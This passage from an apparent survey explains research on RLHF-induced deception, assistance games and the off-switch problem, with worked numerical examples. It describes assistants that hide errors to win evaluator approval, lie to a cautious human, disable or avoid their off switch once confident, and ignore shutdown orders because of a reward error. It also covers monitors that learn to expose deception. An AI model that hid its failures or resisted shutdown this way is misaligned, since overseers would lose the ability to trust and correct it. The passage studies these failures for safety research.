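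In a second example, too much suspicion leads to overjustification. Installing Python is worth 1, and adding the package NumPy is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, with equal probability. The normal log shows a failure but not a success. A detailed log also shows a success, but suppose that extra output bothers the human enough to subtract 1. If she sees no mention of NumPy and thinks the probability that it was installed is only 0.1, the normal log looks worth 0.75 and the detailed one 2.5. Their true values are 3 and 2.5, so RLHF favours the wrong log. If she thinks the probability is 0.9, RLHF favours not installing NumPy, which looks worth 5.5 but is worth 1.

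Lang and colleagues prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, without random noise, and RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, then the worse policy must show at least one of these failures. The reason is that

evaluator's estimate = true reward + overestimation − underestimation.

A policy with less true reward can get a higher estimate only through more overestimation or less underestimation.

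They also point out that the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because her average estimate would then be correct. This condition is close to the one under which interference left the human's beliefs calibrated. In practice, training keeps changing the policy, and the evaluator's beliefs become outdated. Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

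### Repairing the feedback

Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what the evaluator believes, so that the algorithm can infer the true reward from her mistaken estimates. They tested this with a simulated evaluator on four versions of the two examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the modified version found it in three cases, though they attribute one of these to luck.

In the remaining case, the feedback couldn't determine the reward. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so her judgements reveal only an average value for the two. An algorithm could assign a very high reward to success with hidden errors and still fit all her judgements. Where the feedback does determine the reward, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But someone must still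 find out what each evaluator believes, and people don't have beliefs about every detail of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements has the same flaw as ordinary RLHF, unless something else steers the learning towards the true reward.

Another suggestion is to combine low-effort judgements from evaluators with partial views with some that take more effort, from evaluators who see everything. In the CUDA example, if a fraction q of hidden failures get a full check, their average score is −2 − 3q, which is below the −4 for a logged failure when q exceeds 2/3. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators question the AI system about what happened, but this requires a way to get truthful answers.

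People who see everything can still mispredict the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which a user's actions after the conversation harm her, and proposes simulating what happens next before collecting feedback.

### Do assistance games remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that they do, because the assistant's score depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. The CUDA example partly supports this claim. An assistant that maximises the true reward logs its errors, for a reward of 3.5, rather than hiding them, for a reward of 3.0.

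But a shared reward doesn't rule out deception that benefits the human. Suppose the assistant knows there is a 0.8 probability that an installation worked. Running the experiment from the logging example then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4. If the human is so cautious that she runs it only when the assistant says it will certainly work, telling the truth yields 0 and lying yields 0.4, so the assistant's best response is to lie. The theorems about free channels don't apply here, because they concern optimal pairs and she isn't playing optimally. If the reward function also includes a penalty of more than 0.4 for her dislike of being lied to, honesty is best again. The incentive to be honest then comes from what the designer put into the reward function, not from the structure of the game.

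The false display of computers raises the same issue. A human who knows the assistant's policy isn't misled, but one who believes what the screen shows thinks she is choosing a graphics machine. Lang and colleagues call it deception to cause false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth. By that standard the assistant deceives her, although both earn more.

The claim also assumes that the training program can compute the true reward, as it could in the Minecraft game. For chatbots judged by another language model, Laidlaw and colleagues say only that there would be "less incentive for deception". If the judge has program tests that the simulated user can't see, the assistant gains by fixing bugs the user would never notice. But if the judge reads only the conversation, it is in the same position as Lang and colleagues' evaluator, and an assistant can score well by falsely claiming to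 have run a check.

Evidence suggests that incentives affect how honest current models are. *DecepEval* (2026) gave nine models tasks that used software tools, under conditions such as pressure, opportunity or potential gain. Every condition increased deception in every model, and potential gain increased it the most in eight of the nine. These are general-purpose models, so the result supports the worry about ordinary training more than it supports assistance games as the solution.

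Changing the reward may not be enough to change the behaviour. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with a reason to deceive did so 51% of the time. Further training with an outcome-based reward for honesty reduced this to 40%, and rewards that favoured business success didn't clearly raise the rate. In some training versions, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to more than 75%, whether the reward favoured honesty or business. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a given reward, but a briefly retrained network can be far from optimal.

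In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the imperfect evaluator and add a monitor that sees everything the assistant did. They argue that assumed beliefs are hard to specify for open-ended tasks, and that stronger models can evade a fixed monitor. Their monitor therefore keeps learning along with the assistant. It is rewarded for exposing deception, and the assistant is penalized when a separate verifier confirms the accusation. In their experiments with small language models, this reduced deception more than rival methods did, even when the monitor was weaker than the assistant.

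Their guarantee requires a verifier that makes only limited errors and a penalty larger than what the assistant gains by deceiving. In the CUDA example, hiding errors looks better than logging them by an average of 1, and a failure occurs only half the time. Logging therefore becomes the better policy when the penalty is above 2 if the monitor catches every hidden failure, or above 4 if it catches half of them.

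## Whether an uncertain assistant accepts being switched off

Catching an assistant doing harm helps only if somebody can stop it, and the simplest way is to switch it off. A machine that maximises a fixed reward function has a reason to prevent this, because it gets no more reward once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word *corrigible* for machines that let their programmers alter them or turn them off.

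The best-known safety claim about assistance games is that uncertainty about the reward gives an assistant a reason to be corrigible. If the human knows the reward and the assistant doesn't, the assistant gains by letting her decide whether to stop it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove this for a single decision. The assistant is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant has three options:

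- act at once without consulting her, for a reward of U;
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either allows it, for U, or switches the assistant off, for 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting earns max(U, 0). The proof follows directly:

1. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0.
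2. The same is therefore true of the averages, so under any belief, waiting earns at least as much as acting or switching off.
3. If the assistant thinks U could be positive and could be negative, waiting earns strictly more than either.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting earns 2 on average, and waiting earns 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action when it is bad.

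Waiting is better than acting only because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the assistant off half the time while it waited, waiting would have an expected value of 1, compared with 2 for acting. An assistant that assumes the human switches it off at random has the same reason to avoid her off switch.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting earns

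0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. If learning raises the assistant's belief that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.99, acting earns 9.8 and waiting earns 9.9 − 10e, so waiting wins only if e is below 0.01. For any belief p above 0.5 the threshold is 1 − p. In other words, the assistant waits only if she is less likely to be wrong about the action than it is.

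Waiting must also leave the reward unchanged. If it reduces the reward by 0.1, as asking does in the drinks example, an assistant with a belief of 0.99 gains nothing by consulting even a perfect human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With β = 0.25, she misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 7.6% of the time, so the assistant waits if its belief is 0.6 but not if it is 0.99. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

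advantage of waiting = σ² × (average slope of her policy) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the assistant).

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises. If she presses the switch at random half the time, the slope is 0 and the assistant loses |μ|/2 by waiting. For a given slope and probability of being overruled, greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive.

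A designer might therefore want to keep the assistant as uncertain as possible, but the added uncertainty makes it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the average reward was highest when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. The loss from extra uncertainty grew when the assistant had more actions to choose from. The table shows the reward under each of the two beliefs in the running example if the human errs 5% of the time.

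| Assistant's belief that the action is good | Average if 60% of such actions are good | Average if 99% are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, so it waits | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.99, so it acts | 2.0 | 9.8 |

Too little confidence loses 0.4 here and too much loses 3.5, so a designer who doubts the belief should prefer an assistant that waits.

### When there is nothing left to learn

The drop in the threshold from 0.4 to 0.01 illustrates the *problem of fully updated deference*, an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The assistant defers because the human knows something about the reward that it doesn't. But it could learn this by watching her, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to let her decide.

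Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the assistant can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it has other sources of information, it may disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. In the running example, an assistant that could learn U's exact value this way would earn 6, while waiting earns 6 − 10e, so any chance of human error would make disabling the switch worthwhile. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the assistant's sources of information as well as its calibration.

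Defenders of the approach reply that an assistant that has correctly learned what the human wants no longer needs her to stop it. A highly confident assistant can also still have an incentive to let her decide if a mistake would be serious enough. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, and the human errs 5% of the time. The expected value is 4.9 if the assistant acts and about 9.2 if it waits for her decision. But if its confidence that the action is good rises to 0.9999, the values are 9.95 for acting and 9.50 for waiting, so the incentive disappears even in this case.

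The reply about correct learning doesn't satisfy people who want the switch in case learning goes wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people about it. But if it is certain that people want paperclips, nothing they do will persuade it to stop making them.

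Much of the disagreement is about whether designers can build a learning procedure that finds the right reward given enough evidence. If they can, fading deference does little harm, but otherwise the assistant may stop deferring just when people most need to switch it off.

### Errors in the prior or the reward function

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a single programming error can remove a machine's incentive to accept being switched off. The machine chooses between a safe route worth 1 and another worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The second route is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, the machine's code has a sign error that makes it calculate the second route's value as 2 + 52θ.

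The faulty machine expects the second route to be worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that route for either value of θ. The human's orders can't change this, because the machine treats them only as evidence about θ. Even if she gives the best possible orders, the average reward is about −1.05. Letting her order a shutdown at a point on the second route doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates no benefit from obeying.

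If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe route and then shut the machine down if it takes the other one. This earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a route avoids the point where the switch works, the faulty machine takes it.

Carey considers two ways of changing the reward to prevent this. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes even a correctly programmed machine shut down, so it does nothing useful. The second, *utility indifference*, gives the machine the same reward for shutting down that it would expect from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch brings a small loss, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

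Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a system could still fit the CIRL framework, so Carey's objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

A reward model can also be incomplete without containing a programming error. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who orders an action at each step and a robot that infers her reward from the orders before deciding whether to obey. In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features she cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still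 did better than one that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few. Hadfield-Menell notes in the thesis that a robot with missing features may keep making such mistakes indefinitely.

If a robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, she can give an order that the model can't explain. Suppose the robot scores actions by a weighted sum of two features, and its three options have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights are, one of the outer options scores at least as high as the middle one. If the middle option is switching off, and the human orders it because of a danger that neither feature measures, no weights make switching off the uniquely best choice.

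Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to check whether its model of the human's reward is missing features. The robot obeys her first ten orders. For each, it finds the reward parameters that make that single order most likely, then checks whether it would have chosen the same action under those parameters. With a complete model, it nearly always would, so frequent mismatches suggest that features are missing. If the robot finds many mismatches, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when the model was complete.

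The check can't detect every error. Carey gives the example of a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the human orders the good action, the robot's model predicts her order perfectly, so it passes the check. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore her shutdown orders forever.

A designer can also compare how often people stop the assistant with how often it expects them to. In the running example, a human who errs 5% of the time should stop about 6% of the actions the assistant is 99% sure are good. If only 60% of them are good, she will stop 41%. To make this comparison, the designer has to let her judge some actions the assistant would otherwise take without asking.

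### Overruling a fallible human

Russell and other defenders of the approach argue that an assistant should sometimes defer less to a person who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Milli and colleagues, who include Russell, add that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

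Milli and colleagues prove that, for independent decisions, a robot that makes the best use of the orders it has seen does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly from her orders. These results assume that the robot has a correct prior and a correct model of her mistakes. The researchers accept that real models of people will almost certainly be wrong, and recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

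Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this dependence on the prior defeats the purpose of the off-switch game. In Neth's example, adapted from Russell, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and letting Alice decide is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, letting her decide is worth

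0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

The assistant therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. It may mishear her, or she may lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

Booking may be sensible if the assistant's prior is reasonable, but an assistant with a strange prior can ignore people for bad reasons. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, but Neth thinks writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard.

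Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. An assistant that defers must accept the human's decision, while one that only learns from it can still ignore it. In the running example, suppose the assistant believes with probability 0.99 that the action is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. If she presses the switch, its belief falls to 0.84. Acting still has an expected value of 6.8, so the assistant would carry on if it were free to ignore her. If a second, equally reliable person independently pressed the switch, the belief would fall to 0.22 and the assistant would stop.

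Pressing the switch can be weak evidence that the human wants the assistant to stop, even if she never errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies an *inference ceiling*, which occurs when every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose a person who wants the assistant to stop has only one good action, pressing the switch, while a person who is happy for it to continue doesn't mind either way and presses half the time. If the assistant starts with a probability of 0.1 that she wants it to stop, a press raises this only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18. The problem arises because the assistant is literal. If she pressed only when she wanted it to stop, and the assistant expected this, a press would tell it for certain that she wanted it to stop.

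Neth's other objection is to the assumptions behind the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the assistant maximises expected reward and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such an assistant sometimes avoids information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. An assistant that expects to update incorrectly may have a reason to refuse free information.

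Neth grants that assistants might still defer in most cases, but points out that a single failure could be irreversible. Russell's example is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth's objection about misleading answers applies even to an assistant that reasons perfectly, and it seems the more pressing of his two objections because people easily misstate their wishes more than 1.2% of the time.

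### When the assistant has private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Each player receives a separate observation of the world, and then the assistant acts, switches itself off or waits, as before. Even if the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's reward, the assistant may have to act without her approval to get the best result.

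In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for deleting the files and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

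| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which kind of code it has. On version 1.0, letting it run is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, letting it run is worth 2, so she allows it. With these choices, the average over both versions is 1.

The best pair of policies earns 7/4. The assistant runs legacy code without asking. If it has modern code, it waits, and the human again allows it to run the code only on version 2.0. Not asking gains 3 whenever the assistant runs legacy code on version 1.0, because the human would have stopped it if asked.

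The result depends on the human and the assistant each knowing something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that if the human's observation includes all the relevant information in the assistant's, some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always wait. If instead the assistant's observation includes all the relevant information in the human's, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait.

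Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second example, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A code without asking and wait with type B. She then stops type B code only on version 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. With the extra information, the players can avoid the worst outcome and run the code in every other case, but only if the assistant doesn't wait with type A. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less.

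Communication has similar effects. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, some optimal pair of policies has it always wait. In the first example, a message naming the kind of code would let her run it only where it works, for an average payoff of 2. But Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding one possible message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting.

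In another version of the game, the human ignores what she could infer about the assistant's observation from its decision to wait. Giving her more information, or the assistant less, can still make the assistant defer less. With such a human, more information can also lower the reward, which never happens when both play optimally.

The assistant avoids the switch only when that increases the human's reward. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still matter, because the reward function may not capture everything she wants. The analysis covers only one round, with a rational human and free feedback, so it doesn't show how often an assistant would avoid the switch in practice.

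### Making the switch part of the goal

Several recent papers try to make AI corrigible without relying on uncertainty alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an AI that already tries to maximise the human's reward, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a transformation that developers could apply to any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown and other updates even if the original goal was wrong.

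*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and gives a small set of reward functions that it claims are enough to guarantee corrigibility in the adapted version. It counts the switch as working if the assistant ends up off whenever it waits and the human says "off". If the reward gives enough weight to keeping the switch working, the assistant's incentive to do so needn't fade as it learns what the human wants. But designers then have to define the switch correctly, including any ways the assistant could get around it.

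*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) addresses the off-switch game and the shutdown problem together. As its title indicates, it combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences, like those of a person torn between two careers, and non-Archimedean utilities. Such utilities let one consideration outweigh any amount of another.

*The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. Here too, the incentive comes from what developers reward, not from the assistant's uncertainty.

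*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when people should use their limited capacity for oversight. This problem doesn't arise in the original off-switch game, which places no limit on human attention. The paper doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about preferences or to learn a reward function.

These proposals still need a definition of when an assistant should obey. Soares and colleagues wanted machines that allow their programmers to turn them off, and a later definition adds that a machine shouldn't try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead requires machines to respect shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also lets a machine encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Under this definition, a driverless car could ignore the toddler and still count as safe if its designers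 had correctly specified whose requests it must obey and when.
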